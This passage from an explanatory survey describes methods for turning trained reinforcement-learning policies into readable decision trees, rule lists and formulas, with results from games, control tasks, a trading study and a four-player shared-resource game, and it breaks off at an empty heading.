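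To see what the weights do, suppose the town's policy also takes hospital beds into account. The tree has reached its limit on questions, and one of its final branches holds ten records, all with fewer than 20 infections. Each return below is what the town can expect by the end of the run if it takes that action once and then follows the teacher.

| Hospitals | Records | Teacher's action | Return after "restrict" | Return after "open" | Weight |
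|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have room | 9 | Open | 98 | 100 | 2 |
| Nearly full | 1 | Restrict | 90 | 50 | 40 |

Without weights, CART labels the branch "open", because the teacher chose that action in nine of the ten records. This gives a total one-step loss of 40, all from the week when the hospitals were nearly full. With weights, the total weight is 9 × 2 + 40 = 58, and the record with full hospitals makes up 40/58, or 69%, of the draws. CART then labels the branch "restrict", which loses 2 in each of the other nine weeks, for a total of 18. This is less than half the unweighted loss, although the branch now agrees with the teacher in only one of the ten weeks. The weights also make CART more likely to split on hospital beds earlier, while it still has splits left.

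With two actions, the weight equals the return lost by choosing the wrong one, but with three or more it can overstate that loss. If a partial closure would have returned 88 in the week with full hospitals, a tree that chose it would lose only 2, but the weight would still be 40.

Some networks output only the probability of each action. For these, Bastani and colleagues replace the Q-value with the logarithm of the probability. A week in which the network restricts with probability 0.98 then gets more weight than one in which it restricts with probability 0.6. However, a network can assign a high probability to one action even when the choice of action makes little difference to the outcome.

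### What VIPER achieved in 2018

The main test was the Atari game Pong, in which scores run from −21 to 21. The tree took seven numbers as input, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of the screen image. After 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) that scored a perfect 21, as the network did. The team also ran DAgger without weights and compared the smallest trees from each method that reached a given score.

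| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The weights made the trees much smaller, but not all of them are readable. Gaining the last point took 642 extra nodes. A person could follow a single decision through the 769-node tree by answering about nine questions if its branches were of similar length, but few people would read the whole tree.

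Other tasks needed far smaller or far larger trees. On CartPole, a tree with three nodes, and so a single question, earned the maximum score. The tree for the simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. Bastani and colleagues report returns but not how often the trees and the networks chose the same action, so these results show only that the trees performed well.

They mainly wanted policies that a computer could check exhaustively. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree scored perfectly in its test games. A logic solver then found a case where the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth, and the ball gets past it. The researchers located the bad action in the tree and added one question at the top to prevent it. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. An average over test games would not have revealed the flaw,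 and a similar repair to a network would have been much harder.

### Diagonal boundaries

An ordinary decision tree tests one variable at a time, which is awkward when the policy depends on a sum. Suppose the town restricts when infections plus hospital patients exceed 50. On a chart of infections against hospital patients, the boundary between "open" and "restrict" is a diagonal line, which the tree can only approximate with a staircase.

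Vasic and colleagues show how many extra nodes a tree can need, using small grids where the best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. VIPER needed 9 nodes on a 5-by-5 grid and 21 on a 10-by-10 grid, while their method, MoËT, needed 3 on both. MoËT trains several trees together with a weighted sum that decides which tree to use. Training alternates between fitting each tree, mainly to the records that the current sum assigns to it, and adjusting the sum to suit the trees. On the 5-by-5 grid, the sum was 1.06x + 1.11y, with a cut-off at 4, and each tree was a single action.

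With many variables, the staircase can become very large. Garrido-Merchán proves this for rules that cut each of d variables into B bands, when the true boundary is a slanted plane and all situations are equally likely. Even the best such rule disagrees with the teacher in a share of situations proportional to at least 1/B, while the number of cells that the boundary crosses grows in proportion to B^(d−1). Halving the disagreement requires twice as many bands, which with eight variables produces 2⁷ = 128 times as many boundary cells. This is a worst case, and the rule lists in the experiments grew much more slowly. On the eight-variable LunarLander task, they grew from about 20 rules with two bands to about 300 with twelve.

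A weighted sum avoids the staircase but is harder to calculate by hand and to debate. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) judged MoËT's gain over VIPER too small to justify the added complexity, and kept ordinary trees.

### Several decision-makers

Milani and colleagues studied policies that several agents carry out together, as when one office sets taxes and another sets benefits. The obvious approach, which they call IVIPER, is to run VIPER separately for each agent while the others keep following their networks. Its weakness is that each tree learns to cooperate with networks that other trees will later replace.

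MAVIPER extracts the trees together. All the trees act while the simulator collects records, and the algorithm grows them in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a question to a tree, it predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each record. It drops the records in which too few of the trees would match their teachers, since one agent's correct action is of little use if its partners get theirs wrong. A record's weight is again the largest loss that a bad action could cause, but now averaged over the actions the other agents might take.

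In one test, two defenders guard two targets. The defenders know which target is real and their adversary doesn't, so the defenders have to cover both. With trees of depth four (at most four questions before an action), IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of games on average against a range of opponents. MAVIPER's success rate was 44 percentage points higher. The trees help explain the difference. Under MAVIPER, each defender relied mostly on the position of a different target, while under IVIPER both relied mostly on the position of the real one, which left the decoy uncovered and made it easier for the adversary to tell which target was real.

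When a MAVIPER tree of depth six replaced one agent's network, the team kept more than 75% of its original performance in all three test environments. That figure is a ratio of raw performance with no baseline subtracted, so it doesn't measure retained advantage. Milani and colleagues did not measure how closely the trees' actions matched the networks', because they wanted to use the trees rather than explain the networks.

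### When two actions are equally good

In many situations, it makes no difference which of two actions a planner takes. If the town's network opens in some of these weeks and restricts in others, a tree built to reproduce each choice will use questions on distinctions that don't matter. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, instead record a set of acceptable actions for each situation. An action is acceptable if the network gives it at least 90% of the probability of the most probable action. This assumes that actions with similar probabilities are similarly good, and the team chose a training method for which they expect that to hold.

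They then search for if-then rules with a modified version of an older program, CN2, which scores each candidate rule by

share of records covered × (share acceptable among those covered − share acceptable among all records).

A rule's action is acceptable if it is in the record's set. Suppose that in 100 recorded weeks, only "open" is acceptable in 40, only "restrict" in another 40, and either in the remaining 20. A narrow rule chooses "open" in the 40 weeks where it is the only acceptable action, and a broad rule also chooses it in the 20 weeks where either action is acceptable. If an analyst tosses a coin to assign one action to each of those 20 weeks, and half come up "open", both rules score 0.20. If both actions stay in the set for those weeks, the broad rule scores 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24 and the narrow one 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16. The program then selects the broad rule, and the finished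 list needs fewer rules.

On a 20-by-20 grid with a patch of mud in the middle, where the aim was to reach the top right corner, this produced two rules: go right until the last column, then go up. They are easy to remember but lead some walkers through the mud. In the video game Mario, the first ten rules earned low returns, partly because seven of them ended in "jump" and finishing a level requires moving right.

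Coppens and colleagues therefore added a refinement stage. While the network plays, the program records each situation in which a rule would have chosen a different action, keeping a separate set of records for each rule. It then splits that rule into more specific ones. Over 50 games, the refined list performed about as well as the network, but it is less concise, with seven conditions in one of the new rules. The general rules remain as a summary, with the refinements beneath them. Unlike in DAgger, the network chooses the actions while the new records are collected, so they omit situations that would arise only from the rules' mistakes.

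### Rewarding agreement

If the purpose of a tree is to explain the network, VIPER's weights may be the wrong ones. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that VIPER favours return and never measures similarity to the teacher directly. Their method, FIPE, scores a student by

return − η · (π(a|s) − π̃(a|s))²,

where π(a|s) and π̃(a|s) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to action a in situation s. The number η sets how much agreement counts relative to return. The working version is an approximation. After each round it builds a new tree, keeps it only if it scores better than the old one, and stores at most ten candidates.

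The tests used battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with three soldiers per side in the small battle and eight in the large one. The results are unusually helpful because they show return and agreement side by side. They also cover two other kinds of student, nearest neighbours (which copies the teacher's action in the most similar recorded situations) and a support vector machine (which draws boundaries between actions).

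| Student | Wins, small battle | Agreement, small battle | Wins, large battle | Agreement, large battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| VIPER tree | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| FIPE tree | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| FIPE nearest neighbours | 94.4% | 92.3% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| FIPE support vector machine | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

In the small battle, the FIPE tree agreed with the teacher much more often than the other trees and also won more. In the large battle, all five students agreed with the teacher about equally often, but their win rates ranged from 0.7% to 78.8%, so you couldn't tell the best student from the worst by agreement alone.

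Liu and colleagues blame VIPER's collapse on its weighted draw, which discards many records a complicated battle requires. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. FIPE's tree hardly improved on DAgger's in the large battle, and neither of the two students that did well there is a rule a person could work through by hand.

### Rules that name relations

The variables available to a rule can matter more than the extraction method. A rule for a village could refer to "household 3" or to "the poorest household". Both versions may describe the same payments this year, but only the one about the poorest household still makes sense if the village grows from four households to six.

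Garrido-Merchán's 2026 method produces relational rules of this kind as an ordered list of logic clauses. The first clause whose conditions hold decides the action. The program builds the list by repeatedly adding the clause that best balances covering many of the remaining records against matching the teacher's action in them. The list ends with a default action for cases that no clause covers.

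The transfer test used DoorKey, a grid puzzle much like KeyDoor. Garrido-Merchán trained fifteen networks on an 8-by-8 grid and extracted students from each. The students then ran on 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids without further training. Some students used relations such as "facing the key", and others used the row and column numbers of the objects. The table gives typical results over the fifteen networks.

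| Policy | Size | Return, 6×6 | Return, 8×8 (training size) | Return, 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 12,038 parameters | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Logic clauses | 9 clauses | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| CART tree, relations | 17 leaves | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER tree, relations | 14 leaves | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| CART tree, coordinates | 359 leaves | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER tree, coordinates | 387 leaves | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

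The nine clauses worked on both new grids, while the coordinate trees fell to zero. But the trees that used relations transferred as well as the clauses, so the transfer came from the relational vocabulary rather than the logic program. The coordinate trees were also poor copies on the training grid, which slightly weakens the comparison. Agreement with the network was again a poor predictor of transfer, because the clauses matched it in 91% of situations on the training grid and the relational trees in about 99%, yet all of them transferred equally well.

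The nine clauses rely heavily on a vocabulary that a person supplied. One of its terms gives the next step on the shortest path to an object, which requires a search program that the clauses don't show. A tax rule could similarly use a phrase like "households in need", which is short only because someone has defined it elsewhere.

Clauses lose their advantage when there are no relations to name. CartPole's state is four physical quantities, so the clauses become plain threshold tests. Averaged over six levels of detail, they scored 78.5 points below CART trees and 76.2 below VIPER trees, and they weren't ahead for any of the fifteen networks. On Acrobot, the deficits were 15.0 and 14.0 points, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. The clauses were again never ahead, though Garrido-Merchán calls the result a match. They probably do worse because a tree tests a condition once and uses the result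 for everything below it, whereas a list has to repeat the condition in each clause.

### Do readable policies perform worse?

Counting nodes or clauses is a crude way to compare readability, especially between different kinds of policy. Kohler and colleagues looked for a better way in a 2025 study of roughly 40,000 distilled policies. They distilled trained networks from a public collection into linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees with diagonal questions, and small neural networks. The sixteen tasks included simple control problems, simulated robots and Atari games, but about 35,000 of the policies were for the simple control problems.

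They measured readability in two ways. The time a computer takes to choose one action represents the effort of working out a decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes represents the effort of reading all of it. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrote every policy as plain Python code that performs one operation after another. In MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill, the linear policy computes three weighted sums of position and speed and picks the largest. This takes six multiplications per decision, while a small tree needs only a few comparisons.

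Policies rank differently on the two measures. Trees needed less time per decision than neural networks, but a small network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This is consistent with the 769-node Pong tree, which computes a decision quickly but takes a person a long time to read.

On LunarLander, policies could be made more readable up to a point without scoring lower, and a small neural network gave the best compromise between readability and score. In Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and the most complex policies failed to solve the game. On Seaquest, which has 180 variables, no distilled policy reached the target score. The number of variables was the best predictor of how long a good policy took to compute, which is discouraging for work with simulators that track hundreds of households.

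No people read any of these policies. Kohler and colleagues point out that their measures agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to follow than equations. Still, time and bytes don't measure whether a variable means anything to the reader, since a question about infections is as quick to compute as one about the seventeenth output of a sensor.

### From games to populations

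Almost all the evidence above comes from games and control tasks, and none comes from a traffic, epidemic or tax simulator. Coppens and colleagues use the example of a planner for infectious diseases to explain why readable rules are desirable, but they test their method on Mario.

The difference matters especially for VIPER and DAgger. The pole in CartPole obeys the same physics whether a network or a tree moves the cart. In a social simulator with learning households, the households have adapted to the network and would adapt again to a tree. If they keep behaving as they did under the network after the tree replaces it, the new records and the measured return both come from a population that hasn't yet responded to the tree. Letting the households retrain against each new tree would fix this, but every round would then take far longer. MAVIPER's experiments suggest that this problem occurs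 in practice. IVIPER fitted trees for the defenders alongside fixed networks. These trees did well while their partners were still networks, but did worse than MAVIPER's once the partners were also trees.

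## How does symbolic regression turn a policy into a formula?

A decision tree gives the same answer to every case that ends in the same branch. That suits a choice between opening and restricting, but a tax rate can take any value, and a tree with four final branches can set at most four rates. A tiny rise in unemployment that crosses a threshold may then move the tax rate by several points. The formula "tax rate = 40 − 2 × unemployment", with both in per cent, has no such jumps. It is also easy to debate, because it shows that each extra point of unemployment lowers the tax rate by two points, and a legislature that finds this too generous can reduce the 2.

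Symbolic regression is a way to find such a formula when nobody knows its form in advance. Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts the constants. Symbolic regression has to find both the structure and the constants, as *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) explains. The analyst supplies the variables and a list of permitted operators, such as +, −, ×, ÷, sine or "the larger of", and a program searches the expressions they can form. It can't try them all, because the number of expressions grows exponentially with their length.

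### Breeding formulas

Most programs search by genetic programming, which breeds new formulas from a population of existing ones. The program stores each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables and constants at the ends. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) describes a version that runs roughly as follows.

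1. Generate up to 1,000 random formulas.
2. Score each one, for instance by its average error against the optimiser's recorded actions.
3. Pick parents by tournament: draw a few formulas at random and let the best of them breed.
4. Cut a piece out of each parent and swap the pieces. Swapping the u in 40 − u for the 2 × u in 11 + 2 × u produces 40 − 2 × u and 11 + u.
5. Copy the best formulas of each length and nudge their constants at random, typically by about a tenth. Keep a copy if it beats the original.
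6. Simplify where possible, for instance by replacing 3 + 4 with 7, and add new random formulas to keep the population varied.
7. Go back to step 2. At the end, return the best formula found at each length.

Many programs also mutate a formula's structure. *S-REINFORCE* (Dutta, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses one that can replace a piece of a formula with a random new piece, change single symbols, or replace a larger piece with a smaller one it contains. The last of these keeps formulas from growing without limit.

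Adjusting the constants is important because a formula with the right structure but the wrong constants can score terribly and be discarded. *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues, 2019) reduces this risk by evolving several terms and calculating the best weight for each with least squares, so that only the constants inside the terms depend on chance.

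### Choosing from the error–length curve

Suppose an optimiser set tax rates of 32, 31, 28, 25 and 24% when unemployment was 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8%. The analyst holds back two more records for checking, a tax rate of 28.5% at 5.5% unemployment and one of 25.5% at 7.5%. The search returns three formulas, in which u is unemployment. A formula's length is its number of symbols, including multiplication signs.

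| Formula for the tax rate | Length | Average error, five fitted records | Average error, two held-back records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1 | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 40 − 2u | 5 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 40 − 2u + sin(1.57u) | 10 | under 0.01 points | 1.2 points |

If the search had tried 40 − 5u before adjusting the constants, the average error would have been 18 points. That formula would have looked much worse than the constant 28, although only its multiplier differs from the second formula's.

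Plotting error against length gives a curve, often called a Pareto front, on which no formula has an alternative that is both shorter and more accurate. Here the first four extra symbols reduce error on the fitted records by 2.4 points, and the next five reduce it by only 0.4. The sine term reproduces small wobbles in the optimiser's choices that don't continue between the recorded points. The longest formula therefore does worse than the straight line on the held-back records, so the analyst should choose the line.

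Researchers usually fix a rule for this choice in advance. Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, took the shortest formula whose error on held-back data was within 10% of the lowest. In one case this cut the length from 24 to 6. *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026), which distils a network that speeds up computer algebra, keeps formulas with errors up to 1.5 times the lowest and takes the one with the best score, which in that software means the largest proportional drop in error for each added symbol. Either rule picks the line if it uses the held-back records and the sine formula if it uses only the fitted ones.

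How to measure a formula's length is partly a matter of taste. Hein and colleagues count addition as 1, division as 2 and an "if" as 5, and suggest letting the experts who will receive the formula set these weights.

### Where a close fit fails

The formula "40 − 2u or 24, whichever is larger" gives the same rates as the line on all seven records. But at 14% unemployment the line sets a tax of 12% and the other formula 24%, and at 22% the line sets a tax of −4%. The line is shorter, but that isn't evidence of what the optimiser would do in a deep recession. The analyst can check by running the network on situations outside its usual path and adding its choices to the records, as Zernikov did when fitting formulas. As with DAgger, the network may choose badly in those situations, so a formula's agreement with it is reassuring only if the network's choices also score well in the simulator.

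An abrupt switch causes a different problem. Suppose the optimiser cuts the tax to 5% whenever unemployment passes 9%, which happened in 2 of 100 recorded years, both times at 9.5%. The line sets 21% in those years and misses by 16 points. If it misses by 0.4 points in each of the other 98, its average error is still only 0.71 points. But the tax cuts in those two years may prevent a wave of bankruptcies, and most of the optimiser's simulated advantage could depend on them. The one-step loss would show this.

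Squaring the errors before averaging makes the two bad years stand out. It also pushes the search to fit the whole formula to those years at the expense of the other 98, unless the operators include something like "if". For CartPole, the pole-balancing task, Dutta and colleagues allowed only the four arithmetic operations, reciprocals and cosines, none of which is a natural way to write an "if".

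The simulator itself can also contain an abrupt switch. In the continuous version of LunarLander, the spacecraft-landing game, the main engine is off when its control signal is below 0 and runs at half power or more when the signal is above 0. If the formula outputs 0.01 where the network would output −0.01, the error is only 0.02, but the engine fires at about half power instead of staying off.

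### Fitting the actions or the return

So far the search has scored formulas by how well they match the optimiser's actions. It can instead run each formula in the simulator and score it by its return. This takes far more computation, because every formula in every generation needs its own simulated runs, but it penalises errors by how much they reduce the return. Hein and colleagues tried both methods on driving a car up a hill, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a simulated industrial plant, and found that searching for return gave better policies than imitating a trained network.

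Landajuela and colleagues' *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) also searches for formulas with high return, but uses a neural network to generate them one symbol at a time. The simulator scores each finished formula, and training concentrates on the best ones, since only the best formula will be used. When a policy has several levers, the method starts from a trained network and replaces one lever at a time with a formula, while the network still sets the levers that don't have one yet. The trained network helps the search, but formulas are not rewarded for copying it.

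*Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists returns for both approaches on eight tasks. Five appear here, with one standard kind of network for comparison.

| Task | Formula fitted to actions | Formula searched for return | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 212 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MountainCar | 95.2 | 99.1 | 94.7 |
| LunarLander | 56 | 261 | 277 |
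| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 47 | 2,122 | 2,613 |
| BipedalWalker (two-legged robot) | −111 | 312 | 308 |

Imitation came close only in MountainCar. The target may not explain the whole gap, because some of imitation's failures may come from mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations, a problem DAgger was designed to correct.

Landajuela and colleagues reported that their formulas outranked seven kinds of network on average over the eight tasks, but in Guo and colleagues' later comparison, three of the seven rank ahead of the formulas. The formulas still come close to the networks in most tasks despite their small size, but finding them took hundreds of times as many simulator steps as ordinary training. Guo and colleagues reduce the number of steps by using a network whose units are operators such as sine and division. They train it like any other network while pruning its connections,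 until what remains can be written as a formula.

For CartPole, symbolic regression produced a formula that sets the force to 17.17 × angle + 1.2 × angular velocity, which earned the maximum score. The formulas for the walking robots contain nested exponentials and fractions, and few people would try to work through them by hand.

### What two sets of formulas looked like

Dutta and colleagues' method, S-REINFORCE, trains a network and every ten runs fits formulas to the network's action probabilities. The formulas also choose the actions at intervals during training, which is meant to make learning steadier. After 2,000 runs, average rewards were higher than in training without the formulas.

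| Task | With formulas | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 198.1 | 188.6 |
| Acrobot (swinging a jointed arm upright) | −109.9 | −161.5 |
| LunarLander | −274.9 | −294.7 |

These appear to be the rewards of the learning agent rather than of the formulas running alone, so they don't measure how much advantage the formulas keep. The LunarLander result is also very poor, since well-trained networks score above 200.

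The LunarLander formulas suggest one reason. The expected signal to the side engines is a fraction whose numerator has a factor that is 0 unless one particular leg is touching the ground. The expression is therefore zero in the air, so the formula almost never uses the side engines to steer. Someone with only the network would have had to discover this by experiment.

The CartPole formula makes more sense. It sets the probability of pushing left at 0.52 − 2 × angle − 0.595 × angular velocity, so the cart usually moves towards the side the pole is tipping. But when the expression falls below zero, Dutta and colleagues replace it with 0.5. Taken literally, this gives a 50% chance of pushing the wrong way just when the pole is falling fast.

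The constants in such formulas deserve some caution. Dutta and colleagues' formula weights the angle about 3 times as heavily as the angular velocity, and Guo and colleagues' about 14 times. The two versions of the task differ, but both formulas are associated with high scores, so balancing a pole probably doesn't depend much on the exact ratio.

Kubalík and colleagues fit a formula to the value of each situation, meaning the return still to come from it, instead of the policy itself. To act, a controller tries every available action in a model of the system and picks the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and value of the next situation. One formula for swinging up a pendulum had 100 constants, compared with 3,791 and 122,101 parameters in two neural-network approaches. Though compact by comparison, the formula fills about ten lines of print and can't be used without the model,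 so an official couldn't apply it as a rule.

Their results again show that a search method with lower error can find successful controllers less often. They measured error as how far each value formula was from being consistent with its own predictions one step later. On a motor-control task, one method had a typical error of 0.30 and found a fully successful controller in 11 of 30 attempts. Another had an error of 2.57 but succeeded in all 30. On a harder task with a two-link pendulum, no method succeeded fully in more than 5 of 30 attempts.

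### Several plausible formulas

Ying, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Domain Gap in Equation Distillation with Reinforcement Feedback* that genetic programming is slow, sensitive to its settings and prone to getting stuck. Some newer systems train a network similar to a language model on millions of invented tables and the equations that generated them, so that it can read a new table and write an equation directly. Because the invented tables don't resemble real data very closely, Ying and colleagues train the network further on the table at hand and reward it for equations that fit the numbers.

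Other recent work questions whether the search should return only one formula. Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning*, assign a probability to every formula:

P(formula | data) ∝ P(formula) × P(data | formula).

The first factor on the right is the prior, a judgement made before seeing the data, which can favour short formulas and rule out meaningless ones, such as those that add a time to a speed. The second measures how well the formula fits the data, assuming they contain random noise. Boussif and colleagues train a network to generate formulas in proportion to the product of the two factors, so an analyst can sample a hundred and see how much they differ. On artificial data with the highest noise level, the average prediction of the sampled formulas was more accurate than that of an earlier Bayesian method.

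For a tax rule, the most useful output would be the spread of recommendations across the sampled formulas. If half recommend 12% in a deep recession and half recommend 24%, the records don't settle the question. The formulas' probabilities need careful interpretation. The line and the version with a floor at 24% fit all seven records equally well, so their relative probability comes entirely from the prior. And if the optimiser is deterministic, its choices contain no random noise. The method then treats behaviour that the formula failed to capture as noise, possibly including the abrupt switch that matters most.

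Researchers have tested these methods mainly on equations from physics and other sciences, and it is not yet clear how well they work on policies.

### Formulas for societies and formulas for planners

Social scientists use symbolic regression mostly to describe how people behave. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Quantitative and Formal Models in Social Science* (Balla, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that citations among physics papers grow roughly as the number of papers to the power 1.69. It also fitted formulas to economic output, epidemic waves and the growth of 18 rich countries, using one structure for all countries and separate constants for each. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses a language model to propose equations for a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, with data from 24 populations of a million people each. Such formulas could be used in a simulator, but a planner would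 still need a rule for choosing what to do.

*OptScientist* (2026) comes closer by fitting a formula to 127 quarters of central-bank decisions, ranging from large easing to large tightening. But people made those decisions, so there was no optimised policy and no simulated advantage for the formula to keep. The formula also has a complexity of 131, and only 14 quarters were left to test it on.

There seem to be no published examples of symbolic regression distilling a trained social planner into a formula for taxes, interest rates, epidemics or shared resources. The linear interest-rate rule that Rawat describes was optimised directly, and Koster and colleagues chose the form of their resource-sharing formula by hand.

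The nearest case, Zernikov's, concerns a trader rather than a planner. The trader owns an option to buy a share index at a fixed price and sells some of the index short to offset losses on the option. The standard Black–Scholes formula gives the amount to sell. Zernikov trained networks on historical prices to limit daily losses, then fitted formulas for a correction to the Black–Scholes amount. The 2017 formula adds m − 1.045 to that amount, where m is roughly the index level divided by the option's fixed price.

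Over nine test years, the networks beat Black–Scholes by an average of 0.53 units of reward and the formulas beat it by 1.13, a retained advantage of about 214%. Smoothing probably explains part of the formulas' improvement over the networks, because averaging the network's choices over similar situations raised its own advantage to 0.67. Against a stricter baseline, a known correction to Black–Scholes, the networks' average lead was only 0.14. They did significantly better than that baseline in two years and significantly worse in two, so a retained advantage would be meaningless. The formulas still beat it by 0.75.

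The network's worst failure was in 2022, when the index fell by about 20%. The network did worse than Black–Scholes that year, and its formula did even worse. Yet of the nine formulas, that one matched its network most closely, with an average error of 0.012 in the amount sold. The three-symbol formula for 2017 matched its network least closely, with an error of 0.036, but earned more than the network did.

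The trading experiment avoids the hardest part of distilling a social policy, because historical prices don't react to the trader's actions. Taxpayers would adapt to a tax formula, just as they would to a decision tree.

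## How well did a one-line rule replace a trained planner in a shared-resource game?

Koster and colleagues twice compared their one-line rule with a trained planner, using groups of real people who could change their behaviour in response to the rule. In the first comparison, they detected no difference in how much the groups earned. In the second, which had twice as many groups and a retrained planner, the planner's groups earned somewhat more but shared the money less equally. Players rated the rule more highly than the planner.

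### Four players and a field of flowers

The game has a pool of 200 units, which the instructions describe as flowers in a field run by a manager. Each round, the manager divides the pool among four players. Each player keeps some of the offer as earnings and returns the rest. Returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can't exceed 200. If R is the size of the pool, e stands for the offers and c for the amounts returned, then

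next R = min(200, R − Σe + 1.4 × Σc).

A pool that falls to zero never recovers. The planner plays the manager. Its return is the total the four players keep over 40 rounds, which Koster and colleagues call the surplus.

The pool can lose more than two thirds of its units in one round. In a sample round from the supplement to an earlier version of the study, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues' *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), four players each receive 50 units and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned units then grow to 58.8.

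To keep the pool steady, the group must return about 71% (1/1.4) of what it receives. A full pool then yields about 57 units of earnings per round until the game ends. Anyone who keeps more than 29% earns more at first but reduces everyone's earnings in later rounds.

The 57-unit surplus doesn't depend on how many players take part. One player who receives all 200 units and returns 143 also keeps 57. Maximising surplus therefore doesn't directly require a planner to keep all four players in the game.

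Players didn't know that the game would last 40 rounds. Koster and colleagues paid them according to their earnings up to a randomly chosen round, which made it less tempting to empty the pool near the expected end.

### Equal and proportional shares

The simplest policy, equal sharing, gives each player a quarter of the pool. A stricter one, proportional sharing, divides the pool in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round. After the sample round, equal sharing would offer each player 14.7 units, while proportional sharing would offer the four players 19.6, 0, 0 and 39.2.

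One formula covers both policies and every mixture of them:

offer to player i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/Σc.

The weight w is 1 for equal sharing and 0 for proportional sharing. Every game starts with an equal division because nobody has returned anything yet.

Equal sharing rewards players who return nothing, since they receive as much as everyone else. Proportional sharing excludes a player for the rest of the game if they return nothing even once, because they receive nothing in the next round and so have nothing to return.

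In the sample round, the proportional offers of 19.6 and 39.2 are exactly 1.4 times what those two players returned. The ratio is always 1.4 when the manager hands out the whole pool and the pool is below its maximum. Proportional sharing turns the common pool into private accounts that grow by 40%, much as Tacchetti and colleagues observe about a related game. The players affect each other only when the pool reaches 200. They then split a fixed total, and whoever returns the most gains relative to the others.

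### Virtual players

Training a planner takes far more games than people could play, so Koster and colleagues built virtual players. They first recorded 537 games, 303 under simple hand-written policies and 234 under a prototype network. They then trained networks to predict how much of each offer a person would return. Each virtual player takes as input the four current offers, the four amounts returned in the previous round and the size of the pool, and it has a memory of earlier rounds. It assigns a probability to each of ten bands, from returning almost nothing to almost everything, and picks a random amount within the most probable band.

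The team selected four versions of the virtual players that produced a high surplus under the hand-written policies and a low surplus when the manager divided the pool at random. This favours virtual players that respond well to sensible policies, but those players may not be the best predictors of human behaviour.

The method is also circular, as Tacchetti and colleagues describe in their review. Designers need a good model of people to find a good policy, but to build that model they need records of people living under the policy. Tacchetti and colleagues add that models trained by imitation can do quite badly outside the situations they were trained on. Koster and colleagues' virtual players had not been trained on play under the finished planner or the rule, so only experiments with people could show whether the predictions held.

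### Experiment 1: the planner and people

The planner is a network with a memory. It receives the previous offers, the amounts returned and the size of the pool, and outputs five shares of the pool, one for each player and one to leave in the field. Koster and colleagues trained it with groups of virtual players and kept the version with the highest simulated surplus.

In Experiment 1, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four policies. The mixed policy sets w to 0.5. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the players' total earnings are and is 0 when all four players earn the same.

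| Policy | Gini coefficient | Pool lasted with at least one player | Pool lasted with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | about 0.1 | 5% of games | 5% |
| Mixed | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Planner | just over 0.2 | 65% | about 36% |

Koster and colleagues report that the planner's surplus was about 150% greater than that of proportional sharing, the best of the other three policies. Taken literally, that is two and a half times as much. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed policies, but the pool usually collapsed and left everyone with little.

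The planner saved barely more games than proportional sharing did, and the pool didn't last significantly longer. The two differed more in how many players remained active. In simulated games, a lone survivor tended to return more than the pool needed. If that player receives 200 units and returns 180, the 180 grow to 252, and the 52 above the pool's maximum are lost. The player keeps only 20 units, but could have kept 57 and still refilled the pool. Under the planner, groups with all four players still active returned close to the ideal share. This may explain much of the planner's lead, though the evidence comes from virtual players.

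The virtual players predicted the human results well. Koster and colleagues plotted simulated and human games together and called the overlap striking, but they judged it only by eye. They also dropped the roughly 10% of games in which somebody left early. A player who has received nothing for many rounds may be more likely to leave, so dropping these games could have removed some of the worst results under policies with long exclusions.

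### What the planner was doing

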